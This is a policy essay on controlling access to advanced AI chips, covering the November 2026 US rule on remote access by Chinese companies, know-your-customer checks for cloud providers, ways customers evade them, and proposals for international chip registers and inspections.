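When the United States stopped Chinese AI companies from buying the best chips, many began to rent access to them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the ranking of chip importers as data centres there began to serve customers in China. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access through overseas data centres could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Renting may have reduced the need for smuggled chips, but smuggling continued. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI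 Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware.

In early November 2026, some Chinese companies tried to reserve computing capacity abroad because they expected new limits on renting. Traders in China also began stockpiling smuggled chips, but Reuters's sources linked this to fears of a crackdown on smuggling.

Once the rule was in force, the largest companies started moving money to Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on buying and renting Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of that budget to domestic suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, is reportedly training its next main model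 on Huawei's chips.

This fits Heim and Egan's warning in 2023 that a complete ban on renting would encourage China to develop its own technology. The evidence is still thin, because it comes mostly from unnamed people in the first weeks after the rule, and the three companies haven't decided how much money to move. They were also already buying Chinese chips before the rule. They can't switch as quickly as they might like, because Chinese factories can't meet the demand and the same American rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC and Samsung.

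Supporters of the rule can point to its immediate effects in China, where the developer Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with its next main model. Its competitor Moonshot AI has warned that the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Such delays could benefit the United States greatly, even if the rule also gives Huawei more customers. But a government that blocks renting can no longer watch these companies or threaten to cut them off, which were Heim and Egan's main reasons for allowing rentals.

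Industry insiders told reporters that some Chinese companies were still trying to rent access to data centres in the United States and Europe, through local companies with no obvious ties to China. A provider in Frankfurt might receive an order from a German company with a German director and a German bank account, and would have to work out whose model it was really training.

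## Identifying the customers who rent computing power

The provider in Frankfurt can use a method from banking to find out who is behind its German customer. Banks must run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which establishes who a client is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to run the same check. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

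### The check in six steps

The table takes an invented customer, Talbrück GmbH, through a check based on Egan and Heim's list of requirements.

| Step | What the provider does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Collects proof of incorporation, the address, the tax number and the directors' names, and compares them with public registers | A company founded in Frankfurt four months ago, with one director |
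| Ultimate owner | Names everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it | A Luxembourg company owns all the shares, and a Hong Kong investment company owns 80% of that |
| Purpose | Asks what the work is, and whether the customer will sublet the chips | Software that reads medical scans |
| Amount | Compares the order with the threshold and the stated purpose | 700 H100s for six months, a lot for such a new company |
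| Continuing review | Looks for larger orders and for use that doesn't fit the purpose | From the second month, all 700 chips work day and night on what looks like a single job |
| Record and report | Keeps a file even if it refuses the customer, and tells the government about high-risk cases | It asks Talbrück to explain, then decides whether to report it |

Talbrück may not be a front, since plenty of honest start-ups have one director and foreign investors. But the provider now knows what to ask next, such as who will get the finished model. Egan and Heim list other warning signs, including internet addresses in a country of concern, heavy data traffic to or from one, and money from an unclear source. A customer can disguise its internet address for a few dollars a month. It is harder to explain where the money comes from, because renting 700 H100s at $5 per chip-hour costs about $2.5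 million a month.

Egan and Heim would have required all six steps only for customers above a threshold of total operations, set at first at roughly the amount used to train leading models such as GPT-4. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. If a customer was on course to reach the threshold in 100 days at a steady rate, the second warning would come on day 80, leaving 20 days to finish the check. Once the customer reached the threshold, the provider would have to cut it off if the check wasn't finished.

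They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little computing power or a great deal, and anyone who wants thousands of chips has to arrange it with a sales team first. But they also point out that experiments can bring a developer's total use to between two and four times what the final training run needs. A threshold for rented computing power will therefore include some developers whose models are much smaller than the threshold suggests.

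### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Heim and colleagues studied the technical side of such checks in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small providers to find out what these companies already know.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
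| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data, training settings | Normally not | Doesn't apply |

Billing records are the hardest to fake, but they don't show whether 10,000 chips are training one model or answering questions from millions of people. To find out, a provider has to look at how the chips behave. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run in 2024 would keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A model serving the public would normally be busier at some hours than others and would constantly exchange messages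 with the outside world.

The cited experiments are encouraging, but the task was easier. Researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to train software that could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, which is different from telling training from everyday use. Other researchers got similar results with scientific computing jobs, some of them from power use alone. Most of the researchers had run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough, because a provider that tested 400 innocent customers would wrongly suspect about 20 of them.

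Telling training apart from serving users has probably become harder. Heim and colleagues warned that the signs of training would change as training methods changed, and developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. During this kind of training, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do for paying users. No published test seems to have tried to distinguish the two on large, current clusters whose customers were trying to hide their activity.

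For now, these measurements are better for choosing whom to question than for deciding who has broken a rule. Heim and colleagues suggest using them this way, with the customer declaring its plans, software comparing the declaration with the chips' behaviour, and staff following up inconclusive cases.

A provider cannot learn finer details, such as which data a customer used, without reading the customer's files. Customers may eventually be able to prove such details themselves, because an H100 running a program under confidential computing can sign a statement about what ran. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this as a way to check compliance.

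### How renting came under export law

The first American plan for such checks targeted hackers who rented servers under false names. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever it rented, and report training runs above 10^26 operations. A committee that advises the president on telecommunications had already criticised checking all foreign customers, because it doubted that this would stop attackers and expected it to harm privacy and American providers' sales. The department doesn't appear to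 have finalised the rule, and the part about AI lost its main basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

In May 2025, BIS began to move away from its earlier advice that renting out computing capacity does not count as an export. According to Mondaq, a policy statement told chip sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a provider would use their chips to train models for companies based in China. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List if the model might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

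According to WilmerHale, BIS also wants companies to report their own violations of section 744.23, the older rule on data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Nvidia used a similar threshold in early November 2026, when it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 20,000 H100s could meet that condition and still rent 9,800 of them to Chinese customers.

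### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Section 744.24, the main part of the new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets a far lower limit. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS says in its press release that the aim is to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting in third countries. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't seem to affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

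The requirement applies to whoever ships the hardware and whoever holds it, including a data-centre operator that bought its servers second-hand. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt from it, although they are exempt from the separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

A customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule therefore covers the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, but probably not a Singaporean company with Chinese founders. Jones Day describes the test more broadly than the other law firms do, including customers "owned or controlled by individuals or entities in" these countries. According to National Law Review, BIS also expects sellers to keep records of whether a data centre asks its customers about direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which may explain the difference.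 A provider would be wise to ask about ownership in any case.

The words "to or for" in the rule extend it to indirect access, for example when a Japanese customer trains a model for a company in Beijing. The rule applies no matter how small a part of a foreign-made server the American chips are.

The rule covers chips already installed because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, even if the servers stay in place. For example, an operator that has served only Japanese customers for two years needs a licence before it lets a Chinese company use 800 of its H100s.

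"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A seller can't protect itself by not asking, because if the data centre can't or won't answer the seller's questions, BIS presumes that the seller knew. BIS can also tell a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a licence.

The main exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to suggest products or posts. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products or posts, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shop could rent thousands of H100s to choose which shoes to show a customer, but the exclusion wouldn't apply if the same system also wrote the shoes' descriptions. This may be hard to enforce, because billing records look the same in both cases and nobody has shown that the chips' behaviour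 would reveal the difference.

Data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence for existing services. The law firms agree that the rest of the rule took effect at once, although Tom's Hardware reported that the whole rule would begin after 90 days. Under the rule, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, a data centre that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which in practice means it may not get any more chips.

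### 500 chips at one site and 300 at another

A Japanese provider has data centres in Tokyo and Osaka. A Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, in China, already rents 500 H100s in Tokyo and now wants 300 more in Osaka. At 15,824 TPP per chip, the provider can work out whether it needs a licence:

Tokyo: 500 × 15,824 = 7,912,000 TPP

Osaka: 300 × 15,824 = 4,747,200 TPP

Together: 12,659,200 TPP

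Each order is well below 12 million, but the total is above it. The provider then has to decide whether the sites are "linked data centres". According to Morrison Foerster, that means centres networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If Tokyo and Osaka work like this, the provider needs a licence before it hands over the chips in Osaka. Small changes in the facts can change the answer:

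| What is different | TPP that counts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The two sites aren't linked | 7.9 million and 4.7 million | No |
| The customer takes 42 fewer chips | Just under 12 million | No |
| The customer is German but trains a model for a Chinese company | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The chips run only a recommender system | 12.7 million | No, but the exporter must report it |
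| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 and 300 chips | 12.7 million, or 7.9 million and 4.7 million | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the law firms word the threshold differently. National Law Review writes of computing power that goes to "a company", while WilmerHale writes of what "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests adding their totals together. A careful provider would do so until BIS says otherwise. Talbrück's 700 chips come to about 11.1 million TPP. If the threshold applies to each company separately, its provider wouldn't need a licence even if the Hong Kong investment company turned out to be Talbrück's ultimate parent. (US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.) If the threshold applies to the combined total, a second Chinese customer with 60 chips would take the provider over it.

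The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at one time, and the law firms mention no minimum period. It would apparently cover a customer who rents 800 H100s for a day but not one who rents 750 for three years, although the second gets about 1,000 times as many chip-hours. Egan and Heim's threshold has the opposite weakness, since a customer with a very large cluster would stay below it for the first few days or weeks. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track both the rate and the total, which billing records already allow.

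### Disputed authority, and two bills in Congress

WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill will lapse with the current Congress unless the Senate passes it.

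BIS calls its rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. This is fairly convincing for new shipments, because BIS has long required licences for goods that otherwise wouldn't need them if the exporter knows they are for a forbidden use. The claim is harder to defend for chips already abroad. BIS can point to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which counts a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer, but a data centre could answer that it is still the user, still rents out computing power and has changed only its customer list. The 90-day deadline looks weakest because, as WilmerHale notes, the rule doesn't say which prohibition a licence for existing services would lift.

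Congress may soon make part of this argument less important. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The White House added provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act will go into the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, which Congress had yet to pass on 4 December 2026. If the remote-access provisions survive, BIS could defend its authority in court much more easily.

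### How customers escape the check

The oldest problem is that customers can hide behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a planned US Treasury rule requiring companies to report their real owners would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider can't count on an official list of their owners. It can ask for bank references and for the contract with whoever will use the model. For the largest orders, it could commission a report from investigators, as banks do for risky clients. These checks will stop a front company set up in a hurry, but perhaps not one that has done real business for three years.

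A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a reseller with 40 customers can measure what the chips do but may not know who is using them. Egan and Heim propose that the provider investigate anyone a customer sublets to. Section 744.24 gives the provider a strong reason to do so, because access through an intermediary counts towards the 12 million. The simplest solution is a contract that requires the reseller to run the same checks, name any customer above a certain size and let the provider inspect its files. But the information becomes less reliable with each further reseller.

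A customer can also spread its orders over several providers. Three unconnected companies could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer, which would then have 2,100 chips and about 33 million TPP, and none of the three would need a licence. Training one model across all three would be slow, because the sites lack fast connections to each other. The developer could still train three smaller models, or train one model at each provider in turn.

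To detect this, providers have to compare customers. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Providers should also compare ultimate owners, since the developer will probably order through three different subsidiaries. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. Egan and Heim are somewhat reassured by an official statement that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break that law, and they want similar guidance for computing power.

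Colocation landlords can do little themselves to identify the customers who rent computing power. The rule puts that duty on whoever has or is responsible for the hardware, usually the tenant. This works if the tenant is honest, but Megaspeed was itself a provider and would have run the checks.

Some providers also have a stake in their customer's success, or are part of the same company. Heim and colleagues think this gives the developer and provider unusually strong reasons to agree on a false report. They suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for providers. Penalties probably matter more than these measures. Between 1972 and 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing it, American banks largely ignored their first reporting law. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay $500,000 in 1985, though some customers also became better at avoiding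 being reported.

### Objections from business and from privacy advocates

American companies fear that customers will go elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the chip bills with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He thinks the same thing is starting to happen with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

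The comparison is a reasonable warning, but Huawei grew before the limits on renting existed, so they can't have caused its growth. The rule also depends on the chip, not the provider's nationality. A customer that leaves an American provider for a Japanese one will face the same questions if both use Nvidia chips. It can avoid them only by using hardware outside American control, which is still scarce. The objection is stronger over a ten-year period. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese rentals partly because it could reduce American companies' market share. BIS can avoid a complete ban by granting licences, but it hasn't yet shown how many it will grant.

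The cost of the checks depends on how many customers they cover. American financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected much lower costs for computing power, because their threshold would have affected only a handful of developers. The November threshold is far lower. Anyone who can spend about $2.7 million a month can rent 760 H100s at the same $5 per chip-hour. If a provider has to count its Chinese customers together, it must also find out who owns the smaller ones.

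A full check also intrudes on privacy, because it collects the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of a customer's owners and senior staff. That is easier to justify for ten companies than for 10,000. Some of Egan and Heim's warning signs could also count against innocent people, such as a manager who holds a post at a Chinese university. The signs would only prompt questions, but a nervous provider may find it easier to turn the customer away. BIS's test, which looks at where a company has its headquarters, is fairer to such people but easier to evade.

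Heim and colleagues concede that detailed measurements of how each chip is working could reveal something about the customer's data, so the argument that billing data protect customers' privacy doesn't extend to these measurements. They also expect trouble if American providers have to report European customers to the US government, because the European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. They suggest that providers report to the customer's own government instead. An American provider would then tell the German government about a German customer, and the German government would pass on to the US government whatever it had agreed to share.

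## Running registers across national borders

A government can fine a cloud provider that lies about its customers, but it cannot fine another government. If two countries agree to limit AI training, each has to check the compliance of a government that makes its own laws and can order its companies to falsify their records.

Most of the checks in a domestic register compare records kept by different parties, so they are weaker when the government itself may be hiding chips. A company that hid 50,000 chips would have to explain away customs entries, electricity readings and sellers' reports. But a government runs the customs service, regulates the power company and employs the police who would search the building. It also decides whether foreign inspectors get visas. The only evidence it can't easily alter comes from abroad, such as foreign chipmakers' sales records, satellite pictures and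 the reports of other countries' spies. If the country makes chips in its own factories, as China does, there are no foreign sales records for those chips.

### Locating a country's chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure for this situation, written with the United States and China in mind:

1. The government declares which data centres hold AI chips, and how many.
2. International inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and compare a random sample with the register.
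3. Cameras and guards from both sides make sure that no chips leave between visits.
4. Inspectors monitor the factories, so that every new chip is on the register before it leaves.

The third step has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes X-ray it. Gate checks for chips would need to be stricter, because a small van can carry hundreds of them.

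Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to design and introduce:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking their identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite searches for data centres and factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | High | Under 2 years |
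| Location by response time | High | 2–4 years |
| Seals or packaging that reveal tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Enclosures that destroy a chip if someone opens them | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A secure processor that monitors and limits each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

A rating of "high" means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably overcome the obstacles in a year. They have low confidence in most of these ratings. The ratings also assume that governments everywhere are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without that determination, a dispute over who may install a camera could easily last longer than the two years they allow for the gates.

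The measures that need no new hardware are the quickest to introduce, but they require the most access. Ansari finds that, of 20 proposed mechanisms, those a treaty needs most, such as meters inside chips that count their operations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in early 2027, they would be ready between mid-2032 and 2035, and a treaty would depend on inspectors until then.

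### Why chips come before buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips first. Distributed training, in which one model is trained across several sites, strengthens their case because it makes hidden medium-sized data centres more useful. Google trained its early Gemini models in more than one data centre. A government that wanted to hide 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 in each of 20 buildings. Even if splitting up the chips made training 30% more expensive, a state could afford it.

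Looking for unusual electricity use might not reveal these sites, since each would need only about 6 megawatts. A state may also have its own power sources. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, which can each generate tens of megawatts or more.

Factories are much easier to find. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that make the most advanced AI chips, and new ones need machines that few companies can supply. An inspector at the factory can record a chip before anyone can hide it. Factory inspections don't cover chips already sold, so Scher and Thiergart would also use intelligence services to look for secret data centres. They think such a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips but wouldn't rely on it.

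### How many governments have to agree

Scher and Thiergart also argue that an agreement is easier to reach if few countries have many chips. A country without enough chips to break the rules doesn't have to consent to inspections. Only the chips' location matters, so a Brazilian company could still own or rent chips in an American data centre.

By Epoch AI's estimates, an agreement between the United States and China alone could cover roughly 82% of the world's AI computing power. But the other 18% would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, too much to ignore. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years.

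Export controls help keep chips in a few countries, as Scher and Thiergart mention. But the controls also give excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips or build their own factories, and either would make a later agreement harder to verify. The two governments would probably have to offer other countries reliable access to computing power in return for staying out of the race.

### Two designs for an international register

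*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global supply register that companies would report to. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would report instead, and they would also have to gather their chips into monitored facilities.

| | Global supply register | Treaty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Chipmakers, factories and their suppliers | Governments |
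| What they report | Production, technical specifications and sales | Every cluster above the threshold, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Who inspects | Inspectors appointed by an international body or national regulators | Inspectors coordinated by a new technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks |
| What can follow a refusal | Fines, loss of export rights, bans from markets | An order to switch off the chips, then sanctions and possibly forcible disruption |

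The supply register would need reports from relatively few companies. Inspectors would make regular and surprise visits and compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases. The international body might have no authority over governments, but it could warn national regulators about suspicious patterns. The regulators could then refuse export licences or cut a company off from chip-design software and manufacturing machines.

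These penalties would do much more harm to a company that depends on foreign suppliers than to a state with its own supply chain. China's participation is also doubtful. The paper suggests that American and European agencies and an alliance of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could define which chips count. China would have little reason to accept a definition from countries that restrict its access to chips.

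Scher and colleagues propose giving the United States and China equal power. The two countries would form an Executive Council, to which they could admit others, and each council member could veto the decisions of a technical body. A country would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips. Inspectors would monitor production from processors and memory through to server assembly, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

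Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are if they accepted monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't establish that a site's chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft's appendix casts doubt on its 120-day deadline for registering clusters. According to the appendix, clusters with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are expected to be registered on the first day, but the smallest only in the second year.

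The draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory.

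Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stricter. Any member can demand an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Yet no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, so a stronger right to demand inspections might not change much in practice.

The draft has other ways to find secret sites. Both countries would keep using their intelligence services and would receive everything the technical body learned. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and cooling technicians, any of whom might report it.

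If a country still refused to comply, the others could impose sanctions and stop selling it chips and the machines to make them. Scher and colleagues add that governments could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways, and that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable. This threat might deter a small country, but nuclear powers would know that carrying it out against each other would be extremely dangerous.

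### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Proposals for a chip register often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its checks on nuclear plants' accounts make it hard to remove large amounts of declared material unnoticed, but measurement errors can hide smaller losses.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, it expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%. If the plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the uncertainty is about 80 kilograms, roughly enough for ten bombs. In 2003 Japan said that its plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, a gap of around 3%. Officials later explained most of the gap with better calculations, but 59 kilograms remained unaccounted for.

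The agency therefore also relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chip inspectors at least wouldn't face these measurement errors.

Finding undeclared chips would be harder than finding undeclared nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium leave traces in dust that inspectors can detect, sometimes years later, whereas chips leave no such traces and look like any other computer equipment from a distance. Uranium also usually needs enrichment in a special plant before anyone can use it in a bomb, but a stolen chip works as soon as somebody installs it.

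Checking a country's declared nuclear material reveals little about what it hasn't declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting its declared sites. The IAEA later gained wider powers, and *Toward a Global Regime* credits it with uncovering undeclared nuclear work in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. Detection didn't stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and went on to test nuclear weapons.

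Ansari concludes from the agency's work that chip security needn't make tampering impossible if inspectors can reliably tell when it has happened. This standard is sensible for declared chips but doesn't help with chips that inspectors have never seen.

### How much 50,000 missing chips matter

Suppose a country has 1 million H100s and declares 950,000, leaving 50,000 (5%) undeclared. The importance of the undeclared chips depends on how quickly they could train a model. If they used 8-bit numbers and ran at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, they could do about 5 × 10^19 operations a second.

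| Training run | Operations | Time on 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty draft's upper limit | 10^24 | 5.6 hours |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (2025) | About 5 × 10^24 | 28 hours |
| Reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 23 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), by outside estimates | About 5 × 10^26 | About 4 months |

The hidden chips could therefore repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about four months. If the government spread them over ten sites and training took 30% longer, the run would last a little over five months. A real project would also need chips for experiments and would lose time to breakdowns.

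How much a secret project with 50,000 chips matters depends on what other developers are doing. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so in an open race the project would be far behind. If the leading developers had all stopped, it could overtake them. A 5% error could be acceptable in an agreement to exchange information, but not in a ban on large training runs.

A ban would need an almost complete register. About 3,200 H100s could do 10^26 operations in a year, so to rule out a secret run of that size, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.3% of the million chips. If 5% of the chips fail each year, 0.4% might be away for repair at any time, so inspectors would have to trace repairs too.

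The danger from a hidden stock of chips can also grow over time, even as some of them fail. If 5% of 50,000 chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 38,700 would still work after five years. But if algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, those remaining chips could train much better models than all 50,000 could at the start. This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods.

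### Where governments stand

American officials already inspect exported chips in other countries, and the Chip Security Act would add to these checks, but no foreign inspectors count the chips in the United States. China has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips, which suggests that Beijing wouldn't readily accept an American tracking system as a shared one.

In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but he did not offer to let foreign inspectors count Chinese chips. Two months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt. Ansari's April 2026 review found that the international proposals for controlling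 computing power were still ideas or in early negotiation.

In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle, with no inspections to verify it.

Taiwan would be essential to any agreement because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues point to the inspection of Taiwan's nuclear plants as a model. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect them under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for chip factories, which are far more valuable to it.

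Scher and colleagues also suggest smaller steps that don't require a halt. The United States and China could begin by monitoring AI developments and making limited declarations about their chips. Later they could confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of data centres once a year and warn each other before very large training runs. Each side could check the other's figures against what it already knew, and little would be lost if the talks failed.

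### The case against, and the replies

Sceptics can point out that a treaty is least likely between the countries that most need one. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist, but expect it to appear if leaders come to see advanced AI as a threat to everyone, and want a plan ready by then. This is a fair reason to do the research now, but leaders may never come to see AI that way, and the number of chips to find grows every year.

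Registering only new chips would be easier than finding the old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The calculation for 50,000 chips supports their argument if the aim is a ban.

Governments also fear that inspectors will learn military or commercial secrets. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably use a military site, where this concession would help it most. *Toward a Global Regime* suggests publishing the designs of any monitoring hardware so that all sides can look for back doors, although a published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it.

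Even a perfect register wouldn't stop a country from leaving the agreement. The country in the example would still have its 950,000 declared chips, which could do 10^26 operations in about 30 hours. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give other countries much more warning, perhaps a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips because existing AI systems are useful, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of a response. Keeping the chips would leave other governments so little time to respond that they would have to decide in advance what to do.

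Civil-liberties objections are harder to answer. Under the draft, governments would monitor researchers' jobs, interview them about their work and ban some research. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development could put even more power in the hands of one to ten people, and that limits on the inspectors' authority would reduce abuse. That reply will convince people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see a large increase in state power to guard against a danger they consider remote.
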